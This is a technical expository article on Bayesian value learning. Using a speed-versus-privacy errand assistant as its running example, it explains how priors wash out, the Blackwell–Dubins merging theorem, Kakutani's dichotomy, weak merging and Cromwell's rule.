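# Merging of opinions and the lasting influence of priors in learning human values

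## Learning values from feedback, and what it means for a prior to wash out

Value learning is the attempt to have an artificial system infer what people care about from their actions and judgments, so that programmers need not write it all down in advance. One approach is Bayesian. Before seeing any feedback, the system assigns probabilities to the various values a person might have. These initial probabilities are its *prior*, and the system revises them by a fixed rule as feedback comes in. Someone has to choose the prior, and two competent teams may choose differently, so it matters whether the choice affects the values the system ends up with.

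The usual hope is that a prior's influence does not last. Statisticians say that a prior *washes out* when its influence shrinks towards nothing as data accumulate. They say that the opinions of two learners with different priors *merge* when the learners come to assign nearly the same probabilities to all future observations. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem about merging in 1962. But the theorem concerns observations, and the system never observes a person's values.

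### Bayes' rule in one small example

The rule for revising probabilities is easiest to follow in odds. Titelbaum (2022), in *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism*, uses a medical test whose positive result multiplies the odds that a patient has a disease by 9. (A test would do this if it came back positive for 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones, since 90/10 = 9.) A doctor who started with odds of 1 to 1, a probability of 50%, moves to 9 to 1, or 90%. Another doctor started with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Her odds rise from 1 to 999 to 9 to 999, so she still thinks the probability of disease is under 1%.

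Both doctors reasoned correctly from the same result. They differ only in the prior. The factor of 9 comes from what this text will call the *feedback model*, the assumption about how likely each piece of evidence is if a given hypothesis is true; statisticians call it the likelihood. The probabilities after the update are the *posterior*. In symbols, for two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E:

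P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The vertical bar means "given". With many hypotheses, we likewise multiply each one's prior probability by the probability of the evidence given that hypothesis, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Now suppose the patient takes five such tests, with independent errors, and all five come back positive. Together the results multiply each doctor's odds by 9⁵, or 59,049. The first doctor is now at 99.998% and the second at about 98.3%, so for most purposes they agree. This is washing out in its simplest form. The prior still affects the calculation, though, and the first doctor's odds are still 999 times the second's. That gap has stopped mattering because both probabilities are now close to 100%.

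This depends on the tests favouring one hypothesis over the other. If both hypotheses make the evidence equally likely, the factor is 1, and repeating the tests never changes the odds. Hanti Lin points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2022) that a person who starts out twice as confident in one possibility as in another should stay twice as confident after evidence that fits both. Likewise, when feedback cannot settle which of two values is right, the odds between them stay where the prior set them.

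### Reward functions and the kinds of feedback

To apply the rule to values, the system needs hypotheses about values in a form it can calculate with. The common choice is a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome or step a number, higher meaning better. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the standard version for tasks with many steps. There the function R gives a number to each transition, that is, to being in a state s, taking an action a and arriving in a new state s′. A whole course of action is then worth the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted:

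G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R₀ is the reward of the first step, R₁ is the reward of the second, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps after the first counts as 8.1.

People can supply evidence about their reward function in several ways. In a demonstration, a person carries out the task and the system infers which rewards would make that behaviour sensible. In a rating, a person assigns a number to an outcome, or to the difference between two outcomes. In a pairwise comparison, a person only picks the better of two options. Comparisons are quick to collect, and developers of language models use them to train *reward models*, neural networks that score outputs.

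Each kind of feedback needs its own feedback model, because people are not perfectly consistent and the system must allow for slips. For comparisons the usual one is the Bradley–Terry formula, which carries the names of the two statisticians who published it in 1952. If options A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

When the rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. The chance rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to about 95% if it is higher by 3. Under this formula, a larger difference in value makes a person choose A more often, so picking A nearly every time implies a larger difference than picking it two times in three.

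Demonstrations are modelled similarly. Skalse and colleagues analyse, among others, a demonstrator who chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × advantage), where the advantage is how much better the action is than what the best policy would achieve on average from that state. With only two actions available, this is the Bradley–Terry model with the difference in advantage multiplied by β. A demonstrator with a large β almost always takes the better action, and one with a β near zero chooses almost at random. The designer usually has to assume a value for β, so the calculation depends on an assumption besides the prior.

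### An assistant that weighs speed against privacy

The calculations that follow use the example of an assistant that runs errands for one person, such as booking appointments, ordering groceries and finding a plumber. The options for each errand differ on two *value dimensions*, which are features of outcomes that people may care about. Here they are speed, which is how soon the errand gets done, and privacy, which is how much of the person's information is kept from outside firms. Each option has a score x₁ for speed and a score x₂ for privacy, and its value to the person is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The assistant knows the scores but not the weights w₁ and w₂, which measure how much the person cares about each dimension.

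To learn them, the assistant shows the person pairs of options and asks for a rating of how much better the first is than the second, with negative numbers where the second is better. The feedback model is

rating = w₁·Δx₁ + w₂·Δx₂ + noise

where Δx₁ and Δx₂ are the differences between the two options in speed and in privacy. The noise follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so about two ratings in three land within one point of where they should. Suppose the true weights were w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, and one plumber was a unit quicker than another but half a unit worse on privacy. The ratings for that pair would scatter around 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5.

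The prior is the set of probabilities the assistant assigns to the possible pairs (w₁, w₂) before the first rating arrives. A designer might centre it on weights typical of earlier customers, or on a guess.

This example makes learning easier than it is in practice. The person cares about only two things, which combine by addition, the weights stay fixed, and the assistant knows how noisy the ratings are. A real system has none of these advantages, so any problem the prior causes here would be at least as severe there.

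### Three things that might converge

Suppose two teams build this assistant with different priors and give both versions the same ratings. Will the two versions end up agreeing? Agreeing could mean making the same predictions about feedback, holding the same beliefs about the person's values, or making the same decisions.

We best understand how priors wash out in the case of predictions, where observers can agree in a weaker sense, about the next observation, or in a stronger one, about the whole future sequence. Near-agreement about the next observation comes much sooner. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates two observers of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. Before the first toss, the sceptic puts the chance of heads at about 11% and the optimist at about 89%. After 600 tosses, 64.3% of them heads, their forecasts for the next toss are roughly 63.5% and 64.7%,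 but they still disagree much more about the whole future sequence. For example, their probabilities that the long-run share of heads exceeds about 64% differ by 23 percentage points.

For the coin, the gap between the observers' predictions of the whole future equals the gap between their posteriors for its bias, because an endless run of tosses would reveal the bias exactly. But even endless feedback is not guaranteed to reveal a person's values. If every pair of options that the two assistants show is matched on privacy, then Δx₂ is always 0 and w₂ drops out of the formula. The assistants can then agree on every rating they will ever receive while one puts w₂ at 0.5 and the other at 3.

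Whether this disagreement does harm depends on the choices the assistants face. Suppose both have settled on w₁ = 1. If two plumbers differ only in speed, both assistants pick the faster one. But if a service is one unit faster and one unit less private than the usual one, the first assistant calculates a gain of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and accepts, while the second calculates 1 − 3 = −2 and refuses.

Skalse and colleagues build this dependence on the intended use into their formal framework. Many reward functions may fit the same data, even unlimited data, and they argue that this is harmless as long as all of them give the same result in the application at hand. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change which choices are optimal. This condition often holds, but it depends on both the feedback and the use. A learned reward function that was safe for choosing plumbers can become unsafe when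 someone connects the assistant to a new set of services.

People ultimately care about such a system's decisions, but developers can most easily measure its predictions, by holding back some ratings and checking how well the system forecasts them. If the held-back pairs were also matched on privacy, a good score doesn't show what the system would do where privacy is at stake.

### Why "the data will swamp the prior" became the standard answer

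Critics complained that priors made statistics subjective long before anyone thought of teaching values to machines. The underlying difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of the priors, is to determine which norms, if any, govern the probabilities with which an inquiry begins. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) describes the traditional division between subjective Bayesians, who require only that these probabilities be coherent, and objective Bayesians, who require more. Subjective Bayesians must explain how scientists who may start with almost any priors come to agree.

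In the lecture that opens Savage, Bartlett and colleagues (1962), *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, the statistician Leonard Savage argued that whatever objectivity we have in practice comes from the tendency of different opinions to converge "under the weight of evidence". He gave the example of weighing a potato. Beforehand, you may have only a vague idea of its weight, but your probabilities probably vary by no more than a few per cent across any 10-gram stretch between 100 and 300 grams. Then a balance with a standard error of 1 gram reads 174.3 grams. Whatever the details of people's vague ideas, everyone's posterior is now very nearly a bell curve centred on 174.3 grams with a standard deviation of 1 gram.

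It is a persuasive case, and there was a theorem to go with it. Savage proved in 1954 that two people who watch repeated draws from the same urn will, with probability 1, come to agree about its contents. Titelbaum explains that this happens because each of them approaches the truth, which is the same for both. This answer is popular largely because it assumes very little about the prior and relies on the evidence for the rest.

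The potato argument needs a prior that is nearly flat around the reading and not enormously higher elsewhere, and Savage pointed out that it can fail if you weighed what may be the same potato yesterday. He also warned that opinions converge unevenly, so even weighty evidence leaves room for a good range of them. Titelbaum states more generally that, for any finite body of evidence and any hypothesis it neither proves nor refutes, one can choose a prior that yields any intermediate posterior. Shaffer (2008), in *Bayesianism, Convergence and Social Epistemology*, disputes what he calls the "convergence defense" on different grounds, arguing that members of real scientific communities often differ significantly in their beliefs.

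The answer fares worse when one carries it over from potatoes to values. Savage's balance was "tried and true" and responded to the very quantity in question. Nobody has calibrated a person's ratings against that person's values in the same way, and in the privacy example the ratings did not respond to one of the two quantities at all. So "there is plenty of data" settles little by itself. Someone who has to judge a value-learning system needs to ask, roughly in this order:

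1. Do the conditions hold under which predictions of future feedback must converge?
2. Does the prior give probability zero to any values that the person might really have?
3. Which differences in values would show up in this kind of feedback, even in unlimited amounts?
4. Where a difference would show up, how much of the learned value is still the prior after the feedback that the developers have in fact collected?
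5. What happens to these answers if the feedback model is wrong?
6. In a reward model built on a pretrained network, how strong is the influence of the pretraining?
7. Does the disagreement that remains change what the system does, above all when it searches hard for high-scoring options or must decide whether to defer to people?
8. Which tests would expose the prior's influence, and what would reduce it?

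## Checking whether predictions must converge: the Blackwell–Dubins theorem

We first check whether two versions of a value-learning system, built with different priors, must end up making the same predictions about future feedback. Blackwell and Dubins found a condition under which they must. It compares the probabilities that the two versions give to entire sequences of feedback, not to values, so before applying it we have to convert each prior over values into probabilities of feedback sequences.

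Take the errand assistant. Once we fix the weights w = (w₁, w₂), the feedback model gives a probability to every event in an endless series of ratings. An event can concern a single rating ("the fifth rating is above 2") or the series as a whole ("the ratings for this pair of plumbers average 1.5 in the long run"). The assistant doesn't know w, so it averages over its prior:

P(A) = ∫ P_w(A) π(w) dw

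Here A is an event, P_w(A) is its probability if the true weights are w, and π is the density of the prior, which measures how concentrated the prior's probability is around each w. The result depends on the feedback model as well as the prior, so two teams with the same prior can still start with different probabilities for the ratings if their feedback models differ.

### The theorem and its terms

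Let P and Q be the probabilities that two learners give to events in an endless series of observations before the first one arrives. Both learners then see the same observations x₁, x₂, … and update by Bayes' rule. After n observations, the total variation distance between them is

dₙ = sup over all events A of | P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ) |

where "sup" means the largest value, or the limit that the values approach if none is largest. The distance runs from 0 to 1. If it is 0.02, there is no event, however far off or complicated, to which the two learners give probabilities more than two percentage points apart.

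Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P, written Q ≪ P, if every event to which P gives probability zero also has probability zero under Q. In other words, learner P has not ruled out anything that learner Q thinks possible. The theorem of 1962 is then:

**If Q ≪ P, then dₙ → 0 with Q-probability one.**

"With Q-probability one" means that learner Q, before seeing any data, assigns probability 1 to the set of series along which the distance goes to zero. There may be series along which it doesn't, but Q assigns the set of all such series probability 0.

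The theorem also needs two technical assumptions. One is that the conditional probabilities in the formula exist and behave properly, which they do for coin tosses, ratings, choices and most other data anyone would collect. The other is countable additivity: when no two events in an endless list can happen together, the probability that one of them happens must equal the sum of their separate probabilities. Savage's axioms for rational belief allow probabilities without this property, so the theorem doesn't cover every opinion that Savage would have accepted as coherent. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) point out this gap in *Merging and Testing Opinions* and give an example in which two such opinions are compatible at the start but never merge.

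Pomatto and colleagues distinguish two readings of the result. In the first, P and Q are two learners who reach consensus. In the second, Q is the process that generates the data, and learner P's predictions become accurate. They also prove a converse: if P gives positive probability to every finite run of observations and merges with Q, then Q ≪ P. For such P, absolute continuity is therefore both necessary and sufficient for merging.

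In the errand assistant example, suppose two teams use the same feedback model, show the same pairs, and have bell-curve priors that give positive density to every pair of weights w. If an event has probability zero for the first team, it must have probability zero under almost every w, and therefore for the second team too. The condition holds in both directions, so the teams' predictions of ratings must merge. If instead one team assumes noise with variance 1 and the other assumes variance 2, each is certain that the scatter of the ratings will settle at the variance it assumed, and the other gives that outcome probability zero. The condition then fails even if their priors over the weights are identical.

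### Why it holds

The proof in QuantEcon's lecture follows a single quantity, the likelihood ratio

Zₙ = Q(x₁, …, xₙ) / P(x₁, …, xₙ)

which measures how much more probable the observations so far were for learner Q than for learner P. (For continuous data, densities take the place of probabilities.) Suppose Q gives the next toss of a coin a 60% chance of heads and P gives it 50%. Heads would multiply the ratio by 1.2 and tails would multiply it by 0.8, so by P's probabilities the average multiplier is exactly 1. The same cancellation happens at every step, whatever the two learners think. A process whose expected next value always equals its present value is a *martingale*, and the mathematician Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that never goes below zero settles down to a finite limit with probability one.

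Absolute continuity guarantees that there is a likelihood ratio Z for the entire infinite sequence, that Zₙ converges to Z, and that Zₙ is always P's expectation of Z given the data so far. The rest of the argument has three steps.

The first step expresses the distance in terms of the ratio. After n observations, learner Q's probabilities for the future are learner P's probabilities with each possible future reweighted by Z/Zₙ. The total variation distance between a distribution and a reweighted copy of it is half the average amount by which the weights differ from 1. Therefore

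dₙ = E_P[ |Z − Zₙ| given x₁, …, xₙ ] / (2Zₙ)

where E_P is the average by P's probabilities. The two learners are far apart only when P still expects the ratio to move a good deal relative to its present size.

The second step is to check that the denominator's limit, 2Z, isn't zero. The Q-probability of any event is the P-average of Z over that event. Over the event "Z = 0" that average is zero, so learner Q gives this event probability zero.

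The third step shows that the numerator goes to zero. Zₙ approaching Z does not guarantee this, because the numerator is an expectation, and a tiny chance of an enormous Z could keep it large. The proof therefore splits Z at a cap M. For the part of Z below the cap, the gaps are bounded and their expectation shrinks to zero. The part above the cap contributes, in the limit, at most twice the amount by which Z exceeds M. Since Z is finite, a high enough cap makes this bound zero.

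The distance need not fall at every step. A small example from the same lecture has five possible outcomes. Learner P gives each of them 20%, while learner Q gives them 0%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 40%, so the distance starts at 0.2. The first observation reveals only whether the outcome is among the first two or the last three. The distance then becomes 0.5 in the first case and about 0.17 in the second. Weighted by Q's probabilities, the average is 0.233, which is higher than at the start. The second observation reveals the outcome and ends the disagreement. So if two versions of a system drift apart for a while, that alone doesn't show that the condition fails.

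Ronald Miller and Chris Sanchirico found the martingale proof unintuitive, so in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (1996) they replaced it with one about gambling. The two learners bet against each other whenever they disagree by more than some fixed amount. Suppose P gives an event a 60% chance and Q gives it 50%. Q agrees to pay P $9 if the event happens, and P agrees to pay Q $11 if it doesn't. P expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = 1 dollar, and Q expects to gain 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = 1 dollar. If they never stop disagreeing this much, the betting continues forever. By the law of large numbers, each is then certain that it will win an average of a dollar per bet in the long run and that the other will not. Each gives probability zero to an outcome the other considers certain, so absolute continuity must have failed.

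### When only one learner is sure of agreement

The condition Q ≪ P is asymmetric, and so is the conclusion. An exercise in the QuantEcon lecture shows why this matters, using two learners who are estimating a coin's bias (its chance of landing heads). The narrow-minded learner's prior is uniform between 0 and ½, and the open-minded learner's is uniform between 0 and 1. Any event to which the narrow learner gives positive probability also has positive probability for the open one, so the theorem applies with the narrow learner as Q and the open learner as P. It doesn't apply with the roles swapped, because the open learner gives probability ½ to the event "more than half of all tosses land heads in the long run", while the narrow learner gives it probability zero.

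In this case the distance dₙ equals the open learner's posterior probability that the bias is above ½. If the coin's bias is 0.3, that probability goes to 0 and the learners merge. If the bias is 0.7, it goes to 1, the largest possible distance. In the lecture's simulation of 40 coins, with biases drawn from the open learner's prior and 3,000 tosses per coin, every distance ends within 0.0034 of either 0 or 1.

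Before the first toss, the narrow learner was certain that the two would come to agree, while the open learner gave this a 50% chance. The narrow learner's certainty follows from the theorem, but it also depends on the narrow learner's own prior, so it gives no assurance of agreement if the coin's bias is 0.7. For both learners to be sure of merging, each learner's probability distribution must be absolutely continuous with respect to the other's, which means that both assign probability zero to exactly the same events.

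Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, lists as one of the theorem's limitations that, as usually interpreted, it concerns only what a Bayesian believes will happen. He proves a version that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Two forecasters repeatedly announce probabilities for the whole future, and a sceptic bets against each of them at that forecaster's odds. The sceptic starts with one unit of money against each forecaster and may never go into debt. Vovk constructs a betting strategy under which, whatever the data, either the forecasts converge in total variation or the sceptic's winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit, which discredits that forecaster.

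### Two learners and one coin

The coin from the lecture, which lands heads 65% of the time, shows how merging looks in practice. The sceptic's prior for its bias is Beta(1, 8) and the optimist's is Beta(8, 1). A Beta(a, b) prior behaves as if the learner had already seen a heads and b tails, so after k heads in n tosses the forecasts for the next toss are

sceptic: (k + 1)/(n + 9)  optimist: (k + 8)/(n + 9)

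Before the first toss, the sceptic assigns 99.6% probability to a bias below ½, and the optimist assigns it 0.4%. The total variation distance is the difference, 0.99. By toss 600 it has fallen only to 0.23, the gap of 23 percentage points mentioned earlier. The forecasts for the next toss are by then only 7/609, or about 0.011, apart.

The whole-future distance falls more slowly because it depends on how much the two posteriors overlap. After 600 tosses, each posterior is close to a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.019. Their centres are 0.0115 apart, roughly six tenths of a standard deviation, which leaves a distance of 0.23. As tosses accumulate, the gap between the centres shrinks like 1/n and the width of the curves shrinks like 1/√n, so the gap relative to the width shrinks only like 1/√n. For this coin the distance is close to 5.85/√n, so halving it takes four times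 as many tosses. By this formula, the learners would need about 340,000 tosses to bring the distance down to 0.01, whereas their forecasts for the next toss come that close after 691.

The likelihood ratio from the proof levels off, as expected. By toss 600, the sequence of heads and tails was about 59 times as probable for the optimist as for the sceptic. With more tosses the ratio would settle near 76, which is (0.65/0.35)⁷, because both learners now forecast almost the same thing and new tosses hardly favour either of them. The evidence therefore counts against the sceptic's starting point but never refutes it.

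A coin with a bias of 0.65 is a fairly easy case. The lecture also simulates 80 coins whose biases are drawn at random from the sceptic's prior. The average distance between the learners is 0.489 after 500 tosses and still 0.299 after 2,000. The learners are within 0.30 of each other on only 14% of the coins after 500 tosses, and on 68% after 2,000. The five slowest coins all have biases below 0.004. The optimist's prior density at a bias p is 8p⁷, which is about 10⁻¹⁶ at 0.004. Because this density is positive, the theorem applies and the learners will merge, but the optimist needs to see a great many tails before giving much weight to biases that low.

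The theorem guarantees that the distance goes to zero but puts no bound on how long that takes, so a developer who has verified absolute continuity still doesn't know whether ten thousand ratings are enough to make the distance small. Vovk writes that, to the best of his knowledge, all results about predictions of the infinite future share this limitation, and he lists finding finite-sample versions as a problem for further research.

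### How merging fails

Merging fails most simply when two learners start out certain of different hypotheses. Suppose one is certain that a coin lands heads with probability 0.30, and the other is certain that the probability is 0.75. No sequence of tosses changes either belief, so their forecasts for the next toss always differ by 0.45. The distance between their forecasts for the whole future is always 1, because the first learner is sure that the share of heads will tend to 0.30 and the second gives that event probability zero. Probability distributions that concentrate on non-overlapping sets of outcomes like this are called *mutually singular*.

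Finite data can hide such a conflict because both learners consider every finite run of heads and tails possible. The conflict arises only for infinite series, so checking the condition requires examining the models rather than the data.

For one class of models there is an exact test. Suppose that each learner treats the observations as independent, with a definite distribution for each one, and that any outcome possible for one learner is possible for the other. For the m-th observation, let ρₘ be the *Hellinger affinity* of the two distributions, which one gets by multiplying their densities, taking the square root and adding up over all outcomes. It is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 that only two cases can occur:

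- If the sum of (1 − ρₘ) over all observations is finite, each learner is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, and they merge.
- If the sum is infinite, they are mutually singular, and dₙ = 1 for every n.

For two bell curves with variance 1 whose means differ by μ, the affinity is exp(−μ²/8), so the test is whether the squared differences have a finite sum. For example, suppose two forecasters of ratings have stopped learning, and one expects every rating to average 0 while the other expects the m-th rating to average 2/m. The squares of these differences have a finite sum, so the two forecasters merge, and after 100 ratings the distance between their predictions for the whole future is 0.08. If the second forecaster instead expects the m-th rating to average 2/√m, the differences still shrink to zero, but the sum of their squares is infinite. After 100 ratings, the forecasters'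 probabilities for the next rating are only 0.08 apart, but the distance between their predictions for the whole future is 1, and it stays 1 however many more ratings arrive.

### Agreement about the near future

The second pair of forecasters would be good enough for most practical purposes, since they agree more and more closely about the next rating, the next ten and the next thousand. Kalai and Lehrer (1992) extended the work of Blackwell and Dubins to several senses of merging, with the aim of studying games in which players learn about each other. In the terms that came from their work, *strong merging* is agreement about the whole future, and *weak merging* is agreement about every fixed stretch of the near future. Noguchi (2015), in *Merging with a set of probability measures*, explains that weak merging is enough for players who care less about later payoffs than earlier ones, because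 they don't need forecasts of the infinite future.

A learner weakly merges with a process if, for every k, the largest error in the learner's probabilities for events within the next k observations goes to zero. When each observation can take only finitely many values, this happens exactly when the learner's probabilities for the next observation alone converge to the true ones.

The theorem doesn't cover the path that the lecture simulates, in which the coin's bias is fixed at 0.65. With that bias, the share of heads tends to exactly 0.65 with probability one. A learner with a smooth prior, such as the sceptic or the optimist, gives that event probability zero, as it would for any other exact value. The law of the coin is therefore not absolutely continuous with respect to either learner's probabilities, and the distance between each learner's probabilities and the true ones, measured over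 the whole future, stays at 1 forever. A learner who had put even 1% of the prior on exactly 0.65 would merge with the truth in the strong sense, but a prior can give positive probability to only countably many exact values.

Each learner's forecast for the next toss still converges to 0.65. The two learners also merge with each other, even in the strong sense, but on this path the Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees it, not the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Both posteriors come to resemble the same bell curve around the observed share of heads. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does apply when the bias is drawn at random from one of the learners' priors, as in the simulation with 80 coins.

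One prior can therefore achieve much more in the weak sense than in the strong one. A single prior weakly merges with every process of independent, identically distributed observations, and another weakly merges with every process in which the next observation depends only on some fixed number of previous ones. Noguchi also characterizes the collections of processes that a single prior can learn to forecast, using conditioning rules, which sort all possible histories into finitely many classes (by the last rating, for example). Such a prior exists if and only if some countable list of these rules can capture, to any desired accuracy and from some time on, how each process's next-step probabilities depend on the past. No prior can do this for all processes.

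In *Compatible Measures and Merging*, Lehrer and Smorodinsky relax the requirement further to "almost weak merging", where near-future forecasts become accurate at all but a vanishing fraction of times. They show many cases where this happens without absolute continuity. For example, it happens when a learner's probabilities are suitably spread out around the true process, as a smooth prior over a coin's bias is spread around the true bias.

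Next-step results have the further advantage that some of them hold for finite data. Vovk quotes one for his betting game with finitely many possible observations. Let K₁ and K₂ be what the sceptic's initial unit against each forecaster has grown to, and let eᵢ be the total variation distance between the forecasts for observation i alone. (Vovk's own distance runs from 0 to 2, so the constants here differ from his.) The sceptic can then guarantee that, after any number n of observations,

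ln K₁ + ln K₂ ≥ e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²

Suppose two reward-learning systems forecast the same 1,000 pairwise choices and differ by 0.1 on every one. The right-hand side is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, so at least one of the two stakes has grown by a factor of at least e⁵, or about 148. This is substantial evidence against at least one system, and many developers could afford a data set of this size.

For a value-learning system, weak merging is roughly what a test on held-back ratings can detect. Strong merging matters when a decision depends on a fine threshold, such as whether a weight is above 1.5, because two learners can give nearly identical forecasts and still disagree considerably about the probability that the weight is above it.

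### From predictions to the values behind them

Both kinds of merging concern observations, so neither rules out the earlier case of two assistants that agree on every rating but disagree about w₂.

Doob's 1949 theorem concerns the hidden quantity itself. It shows that if the data come from a model with an unknown parameter, the learner's posterior concentrates on the parameter's true value, except for true values in a set to which the prior gives probability zero. The errand assistant would then learn the weights themselves. But the theorem assumes that different parameter values lead to different distributions of data, and that the learner's model of how the data arise is correct. Pairs that all match on privacy violate the first assumption.

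Doob's guarantee has the same weakness as Blackwell and Dubins's, since the learner's own prior determines which cases count as negligible. The theorem doesn't guarantee convergence if the true value lies in the exceptional set, and a learner with a different prior might not regard that set as negligible. This is harmless for a coin with a Beta prior, because the posterior converges to the true bias whenever that bias is strictly between 0 and 1. In models with infinitely many unknowns, it can be a serious problem. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed this in 1986 for the seemingly routine task of estimating the centre of a set of measurements when the shape of the error distribution is also unknown. They used a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over entire distributions, for the shape of the errors. For some true error distributions, the posterior fails to settle on the true centre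 however many measurements arrive, even though the prior had not excluded that centre or any neighbourhood of it.

So a prior that rules out no value is a reliable safeguard when only a few weights are unknown. A reward function that can take almost any shape is closer to the case Diaconis and Freedman studied, which requires a proof that the posterior converges to the truth for the particular model and prior.

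## Finding what the prior rules out: Cromwell's rule and absolute continuity

Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, a web page from a Cambridge statistics project, credits the statistician Dennis Lindley with *Cromwell's rule*, the advice not to rule anything out in advance. The rule is to give probability 1 only to what logic can show to be true, and probability 0 only to what logic can show to be false. Lindley's name for it refers to *A letter sent to the General Assembly of the kirke of Scotland*, in which Oliver Cromwell asked the Assembly in August 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

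Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes Lindley's advice to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese", even if it is only one in a million. Otherwise, he says, an army of astronauts could return with samples of the cheese and we would not change our minds.

The reason is that Bayes' rule only multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability and rescales the result. A prior of 0 therefore stays 0 after any number of updates on evidence that can occur. A prior of 1 also stays at 1, because the alternatives all have probability 0. Suppose a third doctor joins the two from the first section and is certain that the patient is healthy. Five positive tests multiply her odds of disease by 59,049, but those odds stay at 0 because they started there.

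The output gives no sign of this. After each update the probabilities of the remaining hypotheses still add up to 1, and with enough data they usually concentrate on whichever one predicts the data best. The learner can therefore become very confident in a value that is wrong.

### Where the zeros hide

When designers of a value-learning system choose features, ranges and formulas, each choice gives probability zero to every value that doesn't fit it, even though the designers rarely write down a zero.

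The simplest case is an omitted feature. Suppose the designers of the errand assistant never thought of privacy and used the feedback model rating = w₁·Δx₁ + noise. This is equivalent to being certain that w₂ = 0. The person's true weights are 2 for speed and 1 for privacy, and in every pair she rates, each extra unit of speed comes with half a unit less privacy. Her ratings then average 2Δx₁ − 0.5Δx₁ = 1.5Δx₁. The assistant learns w₁ = 1.5 and predicts these ratings as well as possible. It then finds a service that is one unit faster and three units less private. It calculates a gain of 1.5 and accepts, although the service is worth 2 − 3 = −1 to her.

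If privacy had varied independently of speed in the rated pairs, with a variance of 1 in Δx₂, the omission would have made the ratings scatter around the assistant's forecasts with a variance of 2, instead of the 1 that the model assumes. A developer could notice this by plotting the errors, but the assistant couldn't, because it has also given probability zero to every noise variance except 1.

Another hidden zero comes from forcing a weight to be positive. A shopkeeper may be glad when outside firms get her contact details, so even the assumption that nobody wants less privacy, which seems safe, can be wrong. Suppose her true privacy weight w₂ is −0.5, and she rates 100 pairs that differ by one unit of privacy and not at all in speed. If those ratings average −0.5, an assistant with a nearly flat prior over all numbers ends up with a bell curve centred on −0.5 with a standard deviation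 of 0.1. An assistant that allows only positive weights ends up with an average of about 0.02, and further ratings push it closer to zero, making the assistant increasingly sure that she is indifferent to privacy.

The formula that combines the features can exclude values too. A sum of w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ cannot represent a person who doesn't mind losing one unit of privacy but minds every further unit three times as much as a unit of speed. Suppose her weight on speed is 1 and she rates 10,000 pairs in which only half a unit of privacy is at stake. The ratings show no effect, so the assistant puts w₂ at 0, give or take 0.02. It then estimates that losing four units of privacy would be as bad for her as losing 0 units of speed, give or take 0.08. The true figure is 9. With a prior that included thresholds, its estimate for large losses would have stayed uncertain, since none of the ratings concerned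 them.

Even the assumption that the weights stay fixed gives probability zero to a person who changes her mind.

### Restating the rule for continuous weights

Nobody can follow Cromwell's rule literally for a weight that may be any real number. At most ten values can each have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a thousand can each have 1/1,000 or more, and so on. The values with positive probability therefore fit on a numbered list, which can't include every real number in an interval. A bell-curve prior gives every exact value probability zero, including the true one.

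This kind of zero is harmless. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, use the example of an infinitely fine dart thrown at the interval from 0 to 1. Each point has probability zero, but we aren't certain that the dart will miss any particular point. In the errand example, the prior only has to give some probability to weights *near* the true ones, because nearby weights predict nearly the same ratings.

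So for continuous weights, the prior must cover every neighbourhood of any weights w* that the person might have, which means giving positive probability to the weights within r of w* for every distance r > 0. A bell curve over both weights meets this condition everywhere. The prior that leaves out privacy doesn't, since all its probability lies on the line w₂ = 0, and no point within 0.9 of the true weights (2, 1) is on that line. The prior that allows only positive weights fails for anyone with a negative weight.

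### What a tiny prior costs

Lindley's one in a million keeps a hypothesis alive, but the feedback still has to overcome the odds against it. Suppose the prior gives the true hypothesis a probability of ε and gives the rest to a single rival. On a logarithmic scale, evidence adds up. Each observation x adds

ln [ P(x | true hypothesis) / P(x | rival) ]

to the log odds. The unit is the *nat*, and one nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. Let k be the average number of nats per observation when the data really come from the true hypothesis. The log odds start at about −ln(1/ε), so the number of observations needed to reach even odds is roughly

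n ≈ ln(1/ε) / k

The medical test from the first section supplies 1.76 nats on average when the patient is sick, so a doctor who starts at one in a million needs about eight tests. Ratings usually supply less. If two hypotheses predict ratings that differ by d, and the noise has variance 1, then k = d²/2. The table compares w₂ = 1, the truth, with the rival w₂ = 0. For these two hypotheses, d is the difference in privacy between the options in each pair.

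| Difference in privacy within each pair | k (nats per rating) | Ratings needed, ε = 1 in 1,000 | Ratings needed, ε = 1 in a million | Ratings needed, ε = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 69 | 138 | 207 |
| 0.045 | 0.001 | 6,900 | 13,800 | 20,700 |
| 0.014 | 0.0001 | 69,000 | 138,000 | 207,000 |
| 0 | 0 | never | never | never |

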